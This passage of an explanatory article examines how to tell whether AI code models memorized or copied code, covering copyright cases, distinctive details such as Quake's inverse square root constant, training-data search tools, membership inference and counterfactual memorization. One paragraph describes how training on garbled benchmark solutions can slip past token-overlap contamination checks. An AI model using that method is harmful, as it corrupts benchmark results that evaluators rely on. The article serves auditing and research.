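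Copyright owners outside software also objected to the requirement. The publishers' association STM argued that it conflicted with the law's wording and purpose and left written works exposed because they are easy to alter.

Whatever its legal merits, checking for identical code is a poor test of copying. It would flag the three-line averaging function, which is identical in a great many independent files, and miss a recited file with one renamed variable.

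The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, upheld the dismissal on September 16, 2026. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.*, Miller (2026) wrote for the court that Copilot and Codex do not "remove or alter" information in a copy of an existing work. Miller reasoned that, by the programmers' own account, the assistants create new works that never contained the information. The court did find that the programmers faced a substantial enough risk of injury to bring the case. It also held that they had forfeited their argument that the companies removed the information during training.

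The ruling therefore depended more on whether anyone had removed something from an existing copy than on how closely the output resembled the original. According to CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), the court recognised that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence of removal. CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting the companies, acknowledges that AI-generated code can still lead to liability in other circumstances.

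The ruling doesn't establish whether Copilot had memorized the programmers' code. In their complaint, the programmers called some examples "essentially verbatim", but a court hearing an appeal from a dismissal decides only whether the allegations, if true, would break the law. Nobody had to work out which matching lines the task forced. The two other remaining claims, which were not part of the appeal, are for breach of contract. None of the three is for copyright infringement, where a court would normally consider merger and filtration.

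Those doctrines may matter more in other cases. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending copyright infringement lawsuits over generative AI. Most challenge training on protected works, but a growing number concern outputs that are the same as or similar to an existing work.

Courts are also starting to consider whether a model is a copy of what it has memorized. A German court found in November 2025 that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics, while an English court found that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs at issue. US courts have not yet faced the question. Cooper and Lemley, who has represented AI companies in some of the American cases, expect US courts to find a copy inside a language model only if the work is easy to extract.

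That test would not suit short pieces of code well, because a model can easily produce something like the averaging function without having memorized it.

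## Arbitrary details and shared errors as evidence of copying

In a copyright case, the owner has to prove that the defendant copied the work, because someone who independently writes an identical one does not infringe. Direct evidence of copying is rare, so courts usually infer it from access, meaning a reasonable opportunity to see the work, together with features that independent authors would be unlikely to share. Lawyers call these shared features probative similarity. Features that a court would remove by filtration can still count as evidence at this stage, since the question is only whether copying happened.

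For a language model, exposure to the code in training is the equivalent of access. Evidence of exposure raises the starting odds of memorization, and the similarity provides the likelihood ratio. Most leading developers don't publish their training data, so an auditor often has to argue from similarity alone.

### When nobody can prove access

A court may infer access from the works themselves if the similarity is "striking", meaning close enough to rule out, for practical purposes, independent creation, coincidence and a common source. *Selle v. Gibb* (1984) shows how demanding this standard can be. Ronald Selle wrote a song in 1975, played it two or three times around Chicago and sent it to eleven music companies. Eight returned it and three never replied. He later sued the Bee Gees, claiming that "How Deep Is Your Love" used his melody. A music professor testified that 24 of the 34 notes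 in Selle's first eight bars matched the Bee Gees' song in pitch and position, and that the two songs could not have been written independently.

The jury found for Selle, but the trial judge overturned the verdict and the Seventh Circuit agreed. In the opinion, which Cronin reproduces with commentary, Judge Cudahy wrote that Selle could only speculate about how the Bee Gees might have heard his song. The professor also hadn't ruled out a common source. The Bee Gees' side had prepared a tape mixing passages from the two songs with Beethoven's Fifth, a Beatles song and earlier tunes by Barry Gibb. Cudahy heard at least superficial similarities among all of them, but the professor had never addressed the tape, so his count of matches lacked what an auditor would call controls.

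Cudahy thought it appropriate to require more similarity when the evidence of access is weaker. The odds calculation gives the same result, because lower starting odds require a higher likelihood ratio.

Cronin notes that critics considered the decision too restrictive for plaintiffs. The same court clarified it in *Ty, Inc. v. GMA Accessories, Inc.*, a case about two bean-bag pigs, Ty's Squealer and GMA's Preston. Posner (1997) wrote that a similarity so close that it is unlikely to be an accident is itself evidence of access. But he added that a similarity "may be striking without being suspicious" if both works resemble something in the public domain. Two people who photograph Niagara Falls from the same spot in the same weather will take nearly identical pictures without copying each other. Preston looked like Squealer and nothing like a real pig, so the court inferred copying. GMA's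 designer swore that she had never looked at a Squealer, but her drawing resembled it much less than the finished toy did.

Posner also reasoned that GMA had probably had access to Ty's pig because GMA's cow was almost identical to Ty's cow. Tushnet (2024), in *Revisiting Ty v. GMA*, doubts that the pigs were similar enough and suspects that the cows influenced the court. Similarly, an auditor who finds that a model reproduces one file from a project can infer that it was probably trained on others from that project, but may then mistake a weak match with a second file for a strong one.

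### Four invented telephone subscribers

The clearest evidence of copying is a detail that nobody would have reason to write independently. Rural Telephone Service published a phone directory for part of Kansas. Feist, which was compiling a directory for a larger area, asked to license Rural's listings and used them anyway when Rural refused. In *Feist Publications Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service, Inc*, O'Connor (1991) recounts that 1,309 of Feist's 46,878 listings were identical to Rural's, including four for people Rural had invented to detect copying.

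The other 1,305 matches would prove little by themselves, because any accurate directory of those towns would contain the same names and numbers. But a researcher going door to door would never have found the four invented subscribers. Those entries show that Feist worked from Rural's directory, so many of the genuine listings probably came from there too.

Feist still won in the Supreme Court. The invented listings were excellent evidence of copying, but the Court held that Feist was free to copy the names, towns and telephone numbers because copyright does not protect facts.

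### Details in code that do no work

Programmers rarely plant traps in their code, but they leave plenty of useless details by accident. This invented function contains several:

```python
def parcel_price(kilos, zone):
    # Marta says never charge the islands double
    surcharge = 0
    base = 4.10
    zone_fcator = RATES[zone]
    price = base + kilos * zone_fcator
    if price > 61.70:
        price = 61.70
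    return round(price, 2)
```

Python ignores the comment about Marta, so no requirement could have produced it. A comment like "open the file" would be much weaker evidence, since thousands of programmers have written it. Memorized code often contains comments that can be compared. Yang and colleagues examined 381 snippets that a code model had memorized and found documentation, such as licence notices and function descriptions, in 277 of them. A licence notice may appear at the top of thousands of files, so reciting one is very weak evidence of which file the model saw.

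It would be a surprising coincidence if two programs independently contained the misspelling `zone_fcator`. But some shared misspellings aren't evidence of copying, because programs have to use them. For example, the header that tells a website which page a visitor came from is called `Referer` because the original web standard misspelled "referrer", and any program that reads the header has to use the same spelling.

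The variable `surcharge` is dead code. It has no effect on the result, so an independent programmer would have little reason to include it, although abandoned variables and unused imports with ordinary names are common.

The price cap of 61.70 is an unexplained constant. As with the late-fee function, it is evidence of copying only if the prompt didn't include it. Constants such as 60 and 1,024 are weak evidence in most programs because so many tasks need them.

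Statement order is easy to overlook. The first three assignments could appear in any of six orders. If all six were equally common, matching the order would give a ratio of 6 for a model that always reproduces the original. Ten interchangeable statements have more than 3.6 million possible orders. But programmers often sort statements alphabetically or follow the order in the specification, so the real ratio could be far smaller.

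### The inverse square root in *Quake III*

Wired's *GitHub's Commercial AI Tool Was Built From Open Source Code* (2021) reports that the programmer Armin Ronacher was trying out GitHub Copilot in July 2021 when it produced a well-known piece of code from the 1999 video game *Quake III Arena*. The founder of a GitHub competitor wrote in *Is GitHub a derivative work of GPL'd software?* that the copy was verbatim and that the game's source code is under the GPL.

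The function estimates 1/√*x*, which games use for lighting calculations. It relies on the fact that

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{\sqrt{x}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 x$$

A computer stores a number such as 4.0 as 32 bits. If a program reads those bits as a whole number, the result is roughly the logarithm of the original number, scaled and shifted. The program can therefore halve the whole number, subtract it from a suitable constant and convert the result back. This gives a rough estimate of 1/√*x*, which one round of Newton's method, a standard way to refine an estimate, makes much more accurate. Here is the method without *Quake*'s wording:

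```c
float rsqrt(float x) {
    uint32_t bits;
    float y;
    memcpy(&bits, &x, 4);         // read the float as an integer
    bits = MAGIC - (bits >> 1);   // halve it and subtract
    memcpy(&y, &bits, 4);         // read the result as a float
    return y * (1.5f - 0.5f * x * y * y);
}
```

For *x* = 4, the right answer is 0.5. With *Quake*'s constant, the first estimate is about 0.483 and the refined one is 0.499.

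The method requires the halving, the subtraction and the two conversions. The formula in the last line comes from Newton's method, but *Generalising the Fast Reciprocal Square Root Algorithm* (Day, 2023) describes later versions that also adjusted the numbers in that formula and reduced the largest error by a factor of 2.7.

The method also needs a constant of about the right size, but not the exact one in *Quake*. The game uses the base-16 number 0x5F3759DF, which gives a largest relative error of 0.17523%. Day reports that Chris Lomont searched for the best constant in 2003 and found 0x5F375A86, which lowers the error to 0.17513%. In 2016 Moroz and colleagues derived the same value mathematically. Lomont's constant is a convergent solution, because anyone who optimises this version of the function carefully enough should arrive at it. *Improving the accuracy of the fast inverse square root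 algorithm* (2018) points out that the best value depends on how many times the program refines its estimate. With no refinement, it is 0x5F37642F.

*Quake*'s constant is 167 below Lomont's, and the values in between should all work about equally well. If an independent programmer picked at random from that range, including both ends, the chance of choosing *Quake*'s would be 1 in 168. *Fast calculation of inverse square root with the use of magic constant* (2016) describes the original constant as a guess.

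A different task could require the constant. In a reader comment on the Linux news site LWN, khim (2022, *Amazon's CodeWhisperer*) noted that a program meant to be compatible with *Quake* would need *Quake*'s value.

Other details in the game's version would be unnecessary even then. The number 1.5 has the odd name `threehalfs`, a second round of Newton's method is commented out, and the line with the constant has a profane comment. The chance of an independent programmer producing all of these details is practically zero.

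### When the detail is famous

Programmers were sharing this function on internet forums before the game's full source code came out in 2005, and the constant now has its own Wikipedia article. A programmer could therefore know the constant by heart without having read the game's code. If 40% of independent programmers who used this method took the constant from an article or a textbook, the likelihood ratio for copying from *Quake*'s source code would fall from 168 to about 2.5.

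This objection is a good reason to doubt that the model learned the constant from *Quake*'s own files, but a poor reason to doubt that it memorized the constant. A model learns common knowledge from its training data, and the task gives no reason to prefer 0x5F3759DF to nearby values. Copilot's output is therefore nearly conclusive evidence of memorization. It is weak evidence of which copy the output came from, because other websites reprint the whole function, including the swearing.

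An evaluator testing whether the model can devise such a trick needs only the first conclusion. A reprint may be enough for the copyright owner, since Posner counted seeing a copy of a work as a form of access. But anyone trying to show that a model trained on one particular project needs a detail found only in that project, and has to search a corpus to check that it appears nowhere else. Such details are harder to extract. Yang and colleagues found that snippets that occurred more often in the training data tended to appear more often in the model's output.

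### Two programs with the same error

Cudahy wrote in *Selle* that a repeated error makes a connection between two works more likely. Intel used the same argument in *NEC*. It has four premises:

1. Both programs contain the same error.
2. Someone working independently would have been unlikely to make that error.
3. The authors did not get it from a common source, such as a faulty textbook.
4. Someone who copied the program would probably have left the error in.

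If all four are true, the error is much more probable with copying than without it. Suppose a program contains a table of 200 five-digit conversion factors, and one digit is wrong. There are 200 × 5 × 9, or 9,000, ways to get a single digit wrong. If they are all equally likely, a second typist who also makes one mistake has a 1 in 9,000 chance of making the same one.

The second premise often fails because some errors are far more likely than others. In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, each meant to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers ran every program on the same million inputs. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed, but at least two failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently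 at the same individual rates, there would have been only about 130 inputs where two or more failed.

Hard inputs can make programs fail together more often than chance would predict, even without copying. Suppose 2% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random half of them and on nothing else. Each program then fails on 1% of inputs. If failures were independent across all inputs, a given pair would fail together on 0.01% of them. The pair actually fails together on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 0.5% of all inputs, which is 50 times as often.

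Knight, Leveson and Susan Brilliant later traced the faults. In some cases, programmers had made equivalent mistakes, such as comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically sound but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. In other cases, unrelated mistakes happened to make programs fail on the same awkward inputs. Failing on the same input is therefore weak evidence of a shared error, and even weaker evidence of copying. An auditor comparing programs, whether written by people or models, should check whether the wrong answers match and whether the same fault in the code produced them.

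The experiment undermines the argument that shared errors are evidence of copying when those errors are natural mistakes on hard cases, such as forgetting that a list might be empty, stopping a loop one step late or treating 1900 as a leap year. The argument still applies to arbitrary errors, such as a wrong digit in the middle of a long table or a comment that describes a parameter the function doesn't have, because nothing about the task leads two people to make the same one. For an error that is hard to classify, the auditor can count how many same-task controls contain it.

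### A measured standard for striking similarity

In *LiCoEval*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to turn striking similarity into a rule that software could apply. They took 10,000 Python functions from the public training data of WizardCoder, a code model, and 10,000 that the model had not seen. They gave the model everything before each function's body, including the description, and had it write the body.

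A high similarity score alone did not separate the two groups, because some completions of unseen functions scored a perfect 1. The researchers therefore required four things:

- The original function's body is more than ten lines long.
- Its cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through the code, is above 3.
- The highest of three text-similarity scores is above 0.6.
- The model's version contains at least one comment identical to one in the original.

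Only 24 completions met this standard, all of them for functions in the training data. The researchers then repeated the test on 20,000 new functions with WizardCoder and a second model trained on the same code. They found 33 matches, again all from the training data. Five developers and three software lawyers looked at the 33 pairs without knowing their origin. On average, they thought independent creation could be ruled out for 32 of them.

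These results support the standard, but they don't show that it excludes independent creation. WizardCoder had 31 matches among the 10,000 new functions it had trained on and none among the 10,000 it hadn't. With 95% confidence, the true match rate for functions it hadn't trained on is below about 3 in 10,000, so the likelihood ratio is at least about 10. The ratio may well be far higher, but 10 would not be enough to rule out independent creation.

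The unseen functions were also an easy test. To make sure the model had not seen them, the researchers removed every function that even loosely resembled one they found in the training data. This would have removed many of the conventional functions that independent programmers are most likely to write alike.

The standard doesn't rule out a common source either. In the researchers' leading example, WizardCoder's completion shared six comments with a function that reads a Google spreadsheet. The comments come from a sample program that Google publishes for developers. The model almost certainly memorized them, but it could have done so from any of a huge number of projects that started with the sample.

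Xu and colleagues then tested 14 models on 4,187 functions from widely reused files with clear licences. Between zero and 2.17% of each model's completions met the standard, including 1.12% for GPT-4o and 2.01% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked for the licence of the matching code, GPT-4o named the right one 74% of the time. For matches with copyleft code, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet named any licence correctly, in two of five cases.

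Those percentages probably overstate how often the same models would recite code in ordinary use. The researchers chose popular files, and half the functions came from files that appeared in at least 54 projects. They also had the models always pick the most probable token. Colombo and colleagues later found that more randomness in choosing tokens can reduce the copying of copyleft code.

*CodeGenLink* (Bifolco, Annicchiarico and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches the web, rather than a fixed set of functions, for the likely origin of AI-written code. For 201 programming tasks, the tool returned 541 links, of which human annotators judged only 43 highly relevant to the code. The researchers caution that even a close match doesn't guarantee that the code came from the linked page.

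Failing to meet Xu and colleagues' standard is not evidence that a model wrote the code independently. They chose strict requirements to avoid false accusations and acknowledge that the standard may miss many real copies. One completion with a text similarity of 0.88 failed because it had no matching comments and its original was too simple. A completion that reproduced the whole *Quake* function would also fail, because the original has no branches and therefore a complexity of 1.

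## Was the code in the training data, and did it make the difference?

Odd constants and misspelled variable names are indirect evidence of exposure. If the training data is available, an auditor can search it for the code. Finding the code would establish exposure, but the model might have written the same code anyway. To learn whether the exposure mattered, the auditor has to compare the model with one that didn't train on the code.

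### Exact search

A few developers publish everything their models trained on, as the Allen Institute for AI does for its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an OLMo model's answer with all of its training data, which for one model is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

OLMoTrace uses a search engine called infini-gram, which indexes the data with a suffix array. This is a list of every position in the text, sorted by the text that starts there. For the seven tokens of `low += 1 ; high += 1`, the list is:

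```
position   text from that position on
6          += 1
2          += 1 ; high += 1
7          1
3          1 ; high += 1
4          ; high += 1
5          high += 1
1          low += 1 ; high += 1
```

Both occurrences of `+= 1` are next to each other in the sorted list, and the engine can find them by repeatedly halving the range it searches. Doubling the data adds only one step, so searching 4.6 trillion positions takes about 42 steps. If a passage is missing from the data, the search ends where it would have been, and one of the two neighbouring entries shares the longest opening with it. One search from each position in the answer is therefore enough to find the longest matching runs. OLMoTrace took 4.46 seconds on average for answers of about 458 tokens.

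OLMoTrace's settings suit prose better than code. A match can't continue past a line break, so a copied forty-line function would appear as separate one-line matches, and single lines of code very often match something by coincidence. The tool keeps only about one match for every 20 tokens of the answer, the ones whose tokens are rarest overall, which would favour a line containing `1370` over `return total`. But an auditor of code would still do better to search infini-gram directly for passages of several lines.

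### Searching for near copies

Renaming one variable breaks an exact match. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, built a search system, HybridSourceTracker, that tolerates such changes. It works in two stages:

1. An embedding model encodes the fragment, and a database returns the 100 snippets with the most similar embeddings. The database follows links between similar snippets instead of checking every one, so the search time grows very slowly with the size of the collection.
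2. Winnowing, the fingerprinting method behind MOSS, ranks those 100 by how many fingerprints they share with the fragment.

The researchers tested the system on fragments cut from a collection of 100,000 snippets, after randomly renaming some of the frequent words. They scored each search as 1 divided by the rank of the true source, so first place earned 100% and second place 50%. The table gives average scores.

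| Fragment length | HybridSourceTracker | Winnowing alone | OLMoTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 10.5% | 20.4% | 26.1% |
| 30 tokens | 68.9% | 68.3% | 39.2% |
| 60 tokens | 89.6% | 84.2% | 44.3% |
| 240 tokens | 98.2% | 95.4% | 59.1% |

Sixty tokens is about six lines of code. OLMoTrace did worse on longer fragments because each renamed variable split a long match into short ones, which many other snippets also contained.

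Gurioli and colleagues designed the system for billions of files, but they measured its accuracy on at most 100,000 snippets and only extrapolated its speed to the full scale. A larger collection would contain more similar snippets, so the true source would presumably rank lower. Every test fragment also had a source in the collection. If a model wrote code independently, the system would still return the 100 closest snippets, even though none of them was the source. The researchers note that a retrieved match does not establish memorization.

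### When the training data is closed

People who can't see the training data have to search public code instead. CodeGenLink searches the web for matches to AI-written code. With a clone-detection threshold of 0.5, about nine in ten of the links it displayed were relevant, and with a threshold of 0.8 all of them were. But Bifolco and colleagues found no highly relevant link for most tasks. The tool also can't show whether a matching page is older than the model's answer or whether the code on it was written by an AI.

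Dates were also a problem for *AgentSeal*, an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. It found text from the gold patch outside the original project for 234 tasks, or 32%. Some copies may be older than a model's training data, but others may come from evaluation projects that copied the benchmark after its release. Without dates, the 234 tasks are cases to investigate, and the audit does not present 32% as a contamination rate.

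The same audit found only 12 tasks whose content overlapped with an index meant to represent training corpora. It also marked 76 source repositories as probable members of The Stack v2, a large public collection of code, using a compact index that sometimes gives false positives. Such a match is better evidence of exposure than an undated copy on GitHub, but it doesn't show that a particular closed model trained on The Stack v2.

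### Inferring exposure from the model

An auditor who can't search the training data can examine the model's probabilities. Training makes the text a model has seen more probable, so an unusually probable function may have been in the training data. Tests that use this idea are called membership inference. Code poses a difficulty for these tests because the averaging function, for example, would be highly probable whether or not the model had seen any particular copy.

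Li and colleagues tried seven such methods on eight code models. Their test set, CodeSnitch, has 9,000 functions in Python, Java and C++. The simplest method scores a function *x* of *N* tokens by the average logarithm of its token probabilities:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})$$

Other methods average only the least probable tokens, or compare the score with that of a smaller model or of slightly altered code. ReCaLL, the most successful, measures how much the score changes when the prompt begins with functions the model has not seen.

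On Python, the simplest method had an average AUC of 0.612, where 0.5 is guessing. ReCaLL was the only method to beat it, at 0.796. Looking only at the least probable tokens didn't help, apparently because a new variable name is hard to predict whether or not the model has seen the function. Short functions were especially difficult. With the model StarCoder2-7B, the simplest method scored 0.536 on functions of 100 to 200 tokens and 0.615 on those of 200 to 300.

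The researchers then altered the training functions to make clones of Types 1 to 3, leaving the unseen functions as they were. These are the AUCs for StarCoder2-7B:

| Change to the training functions | Simplest method | ReCaLL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.608 | 0.830 |
| New formatting (Type 1) | 0.600 | 0.839 |
| Names replaced with synonyms (Type 2) | 0.548 | 0.811 |
| 10% of lines changed (Type 3) | 0.517 | 0.766 |
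| 50% of lines changed (Type 3) | 0.483 | 0.730 |
| New names and 20% of lines changed | 0.466 | 0.699 |

An AUC below 0.5 means the altered training functions usually looked less familiar than functions the model had never seen. Unusual names make any code less probable, which accounts for much of the drop. When the researchers replaced the names in both groups, the simplest method scored 0.616, about the same as before.

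Even the modest scores on unaltered code may be too high, because the unseen functions are all newer than the training functions. The unseen functions come from repositories created after January 1, 2024, and many use programming interfaces released that year. A method could do well just by telling old code from new. Li and colleagues suspect that this helped ReCaLL, since recent code at the start of the prompt makes other recent code easier to predict. When they started the prompt with code from different repositories, which shared less text with the test functions, the AUC hardly changed. But those repositories were also recent, so this check does not rule out an effect of age.

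### Why membership inference can't prove training

In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024), the objection is more fundamental. Anyone who accuses a developer of training on some code has to show that the test would rarely give a positive result if the accusation were false. The relevant false positive rate is

$$\text{FPR} = P(\text{positive result} \mid \text{the model trained without this code})$$

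A test for whether code was in the training data has a false positive rate, and measuring it would mean training many versions of the model without the code and counting how many still test positive. An outsider can't do this because they don't know the rest of the training data and couldn't afford the training.

Researchers usually estimate the test's false positive rate by running it on other code that the model can't have seen. This measures how often one model gives positive results for different pieces of code. The relevant rate is how often different models trained without this particular code would give a positive result for it. Zhang and colleagues construct an example in which the two rates differ. Suppose that half of all models trained without a certain function would still assign it a high probability, but no model would assign a high probability to any of the comparison functions.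 The test would then have a measured false positive rate of zero, but a true rate of 50% for that function.

Choosing better comparison code doesn't fully solve the problem. Code published just after the training cutoff resembles code published just before it, so it is a useful comparison only for code from that narrow period. An author could instead compare a published work with unpublished drafts, but publication leads other people to write about the work. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on none of the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because its training data would include reviews and encyclopedia articles about them. Similarly, a model could learn the constant in *Quake*'s inverse square root from an article without training on the game's code.

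Earlier work had found practical weaknesses in these tests. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) showed that they often flag examples that were not in the training data but closely resemble ones that were. A test may therefore recognise a family of similar functions without identifying which one the model saw. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argued that researchers should report how many true cases a test finds at false positive rates of 0.1% or less. Most earlier tests did poorly by that standard. Li and colleagues report only AUCs, which can be fairly high even if a test can't identify a single function with confidence.

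*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that can be added to existing tests and guarantees a limit on the expected share of flags that are wrong. But a guarantee like this requires some knowledge of how the test behaves on comparable data that the model did not see. Researchers can get that knowledge in a laboratory, where they know what the model trained on. Zhang and colleagues say outsiders can't get it for a closed model.

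### Three sounder kinds of proof

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence. The first is a canary, a random string that the owner plants in the code before publishing it. For example, a programmer might draw one of 1,000 possible strings at random, put it in a comment, and later rank all 1,000 by the probability the model assigns them. If the model never saw the comment, the planted string is equally likely to have any rank, so it has a 1% chance of being in the top ten. In general, the chance of being in the top *k* of *n* is *k*/*n*. Nobody has to retrain the model, because the randomness comes from the programmer's draw. The method doesn't work for code published without a canary, and it requires access to the model's probabilities.

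The second is a watermark, a hidden statistical preference for certain words in published text. A model trained on enough of that text will pick up the preference. Watermarking is probably harder in code, where many tokens have no acceptable substitute.

The third is extraction, in which the model reproduces a long passage. If an auditor tries *m* prompts, and *u* continuations are plausible and about equally likely, then

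$$\text{FPR} \lesssim \frac{m}{u}$$

With ten prompts, the rate is at most about 1 in 100,000 if there are a million plausible continuations. If there are only five ways to finish the averaging function, the limit is above 1, so it rules out nothing. Plausible continuations are also rarely equally likely, so an auditor would need same-task controls to see how common the extracted version is.

### Output that isn't in the data

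The retraining experiment by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed that an extracted passage also need not appear word for word in the training data. The researchers checked a random sample of the sequences that models could still complete without an exact copy in their training data, and found near-duplicates for all of them. They found no case in which a model had composed a distinctive passage. If a search fails to find a long, distinctive passage that a model produced, the search was most likely too strict. However, their largest model had only 2.8 billion weights, and bigger models may produce more without a copy.

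*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the experiment with a small OLMo model. Many of the texts the model had memorized were licence notices and other boilerplate. Such texts tend to exist in many slightly different versions, so deleting one exact wording leaves plenty of near copies.

Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could exploit this. They took passages published too recently for the models to have seen, made up to 2,000 garbled versions of each, and trained models on those. In one test, they replaced about half the tokens with random ones, and even a model with half a billion weights could then complete the original passage word for word. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case often worked too. A dishonest developer could therefore train a model on benchmark solutions and still pass a contamination check that looks for shared runs of tokens.

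### Would the model have written it anyway?

Even certain exposure doesn't show that a model needed the code. What matters is what the same model would have written without it. Feldman proposed a measure of this for classifiers in 2020, and *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) adapted it to language models so as to exclude common knowledge. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the definition:

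$$\text{mem}(x) = \underset{S \ni x}{\mathbb{E}}\big[L(A(S),x)\big] - \underset{S' \not\ni x}{\mathbb{E}}\big[L(A(S'),x)\big]$$

Here *S* and *S′* are random subsets of the training data, and only *S* contains the example *x*. *A* is the training procedure, and *L* measures how accurately the resulting model predicts *x*. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over many subsets and training runs. The score is the average accuracy of models that saw the example minus the average accuracy of models that didn't.

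According to *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), the original experiments used 400 models. The high-scoring texts were generally unconventional, such as tables, passages in capitals and texts in several languages.

If 50% of models that saw the retry function from the introduction can reproduce it, compared with 0.01% of those that didn't, its score is almost 0.5. If 60% of models write the averaging function the same way whether or not they saw a particular file, that file's score is zero. The likelihood ratio uses much the same probabilities but divides them instead of subtracting.

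A score near zero can also mean that the training data contains many copies of the code. If a researcher removes one copy of *Quake*'s function, the model can still memorize it from the others, so that copy's score is near zero even though the model memorized the function. Testing whether a model could devise the trick independently would mean removing every near copy, and probably the articles that explain the trick.

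### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Training hundreds of large models is too expensive, so Meeus and colleagues used an approximation. Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints. A checkpoint from before the model trained on a particular collection can serve as the reference model. The researchers counted a function as functionally memorized if it met three conditions:

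1. The exposed model's version behaves like the original on at least 80% of the test inputs.
2. Its text is not a near copy, meaning that its BLEU score is below 0.75.
3. The reference model's version, written from the same prompt, does not behave like the original.

A coding agent ran the execution test with ten inputs per function. The second condition excludes near-verbatim copies, which the researchers counted separately, and the third is the counterfactual one.

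They made the comparison for four open models:

| Exposed model | Reference model | Languages tested |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-32B and OLMo-3-7B, after a late training stage | The same models before that stage | Python, Java, C, Rust, Go |
| StarCoder-15B | StarCoderBase, before extra training on Python | Python |
| CrystalCoder-7B | An earlier checkpoint | Python |

The functions were 10 to 50 lines long. A language model selected them for meaningful logic and excluded textbook algorithms, tutorials and contest solutions. Only 7% to 10% of the sampled functions passed. The results therefore describe unusually specific code and shouldn't be read as rates for code in general.

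The near-verbatim rates in the introduction, 1.6% for the exposed model and 1.2% for the reference model, are for OLMo-3-32B on CraneCode, a collection of heavily rewritten Python. Only 0.5% of the functions were counterfactually memorized, meaning that the exposed model matched them and the reference model didn't. Out of 5,000 functions, the exposed model matched about 80 and the reference model about 60, and about 25 were counterfactually memorized. The reference model therefore also matched roughly 55 of the exposed model's 80 near copies. All 80 functions were in the later training data, but that training made a visible difference for fewer than a third of them. Across all the collections and models, between 0.3% and 1.0% of functions were counterfactually memorized in this near-verbatim sense.

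Functional memorization was at least as common in OLMo-3-32B. The rates were:

- 1.0% to 3.4% for OLMo-3-32B, with the highest in C and Rust and about half as much in Java and Go;
- 0.7% to 2.8% for OLMo-3-7B;
- 0.3% to 0.5% for StarCoder and CrystalCoder.

The second condition already excludes near copies from these rates. Text comparison missed 92.2% of all the functions that the execution test flagged for OLMo-3-32B. Of the functions that text comparison flagged, 66.9% did not behave like the original, and some shared only boilerplate or documentation with it. An audit that compares only text would therefore miss most of the reproduced logic, and many of its matches would contain little of the original's logic.

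The researchers also counted near-duplicates in the later training data. Python functions that OLMo-3-32B reproduced almost verbatim averaged 4.8 textual near-duplicates, compared with 0.2 for functions it did not reproduce. Functions that it reproduced only in behaviour averaged 83 semantic near-duplicates, which are similar in meaning but worded differently, compared with 14. In the example they examined, the closest of these contained similar logic in various forms. The model may have learned this logic from the whole group, in which case removing any single file would probably have made little difference.

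### How far to trust the difference

The experiment can undercount memorization if the reference model has already trained on the code, because any function it memorized earlier fails the third condition. One of the OLMo collections, Stack-Edu, was also in the models' earlier training data, and StarCoderBase had already trained on the Python code later used to train StarCoder. In these cases the experiment measures the effect of additional exposure. CraneCode is a better test of first exposure because its code had been heavily rewritten, but the earlier data may still contain near copies.

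The opposite error is to mistake skill for memorization. The late training stage included much more than the tested functions and may have made the model a better programmer, which could explain why only the exposed model got some functions right. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge this, but better programming wouldn't help a model guess an arbitrary rule that the prompt leaves out, such as a fee cap.

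Chance is a third problem. The definition of counterfactual memorization averages over many models, while this experiment compares one completion from each of two models. Small changes in a model's weights can turn a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse, and the third condition counts only the changes in the exposed model's favour. Suppose the later training taught the exposed model nothing about 1,000 functions, but by chance it gained 20 matches and lost 20. The 20 gains could count as memorized, a rate of 2%, even though the exposed model matched no more functions than the reference model. Sampling many completions from both models would give a better estimate.

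Outsiders can't do any of this when a developer releases neither its training data nor its earlier checkpoints. An older model from the same company is a poor substitute because it differs in far more than one collection of code. A smaller model from the same family may have trained on the same files. When Li and colleagues used smaller models for comparison, the average AUC was only 0.583. Outsiders can instead test a model on tasks newer than its training data, but they can't learn from those tasks whether its output depended on exposure to an older piece of code. Developers have the checkpoints and the data, so they could run the comparison and publish the rates without releasing either.

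## What a low similarity score shows

High similarity can be evidence of copying, and people sometimes treat low similarity as evidence against it. In March 2026, the maintainer of a widely used Python library cited a very low similarity score to defend releasing an AI-written version under a new licence.

### The chardet dispute

The library, chardet, guesses which character encoding a piece of text uses. Mark Pilgrim adapted it from Mozilla's C++ code in 2006 and published it under the LGPL, a copyleft licence. Dan Blanchard has maintained it since 2012. Blanchard recounts in *chardet rewrite controversy* that the LGPL kept chardet out of Python's standard library. He rewrote the library in five days with Anthropic's Claude and released the result as version 7.0.0 under the MIT licence, which lets people reuse code without sharing their own. chardet's *Changelog* (2026) describes it as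 a "ground-up, MIT-licensed rewrite" that runs 41 times as fast as version 6.0.0.

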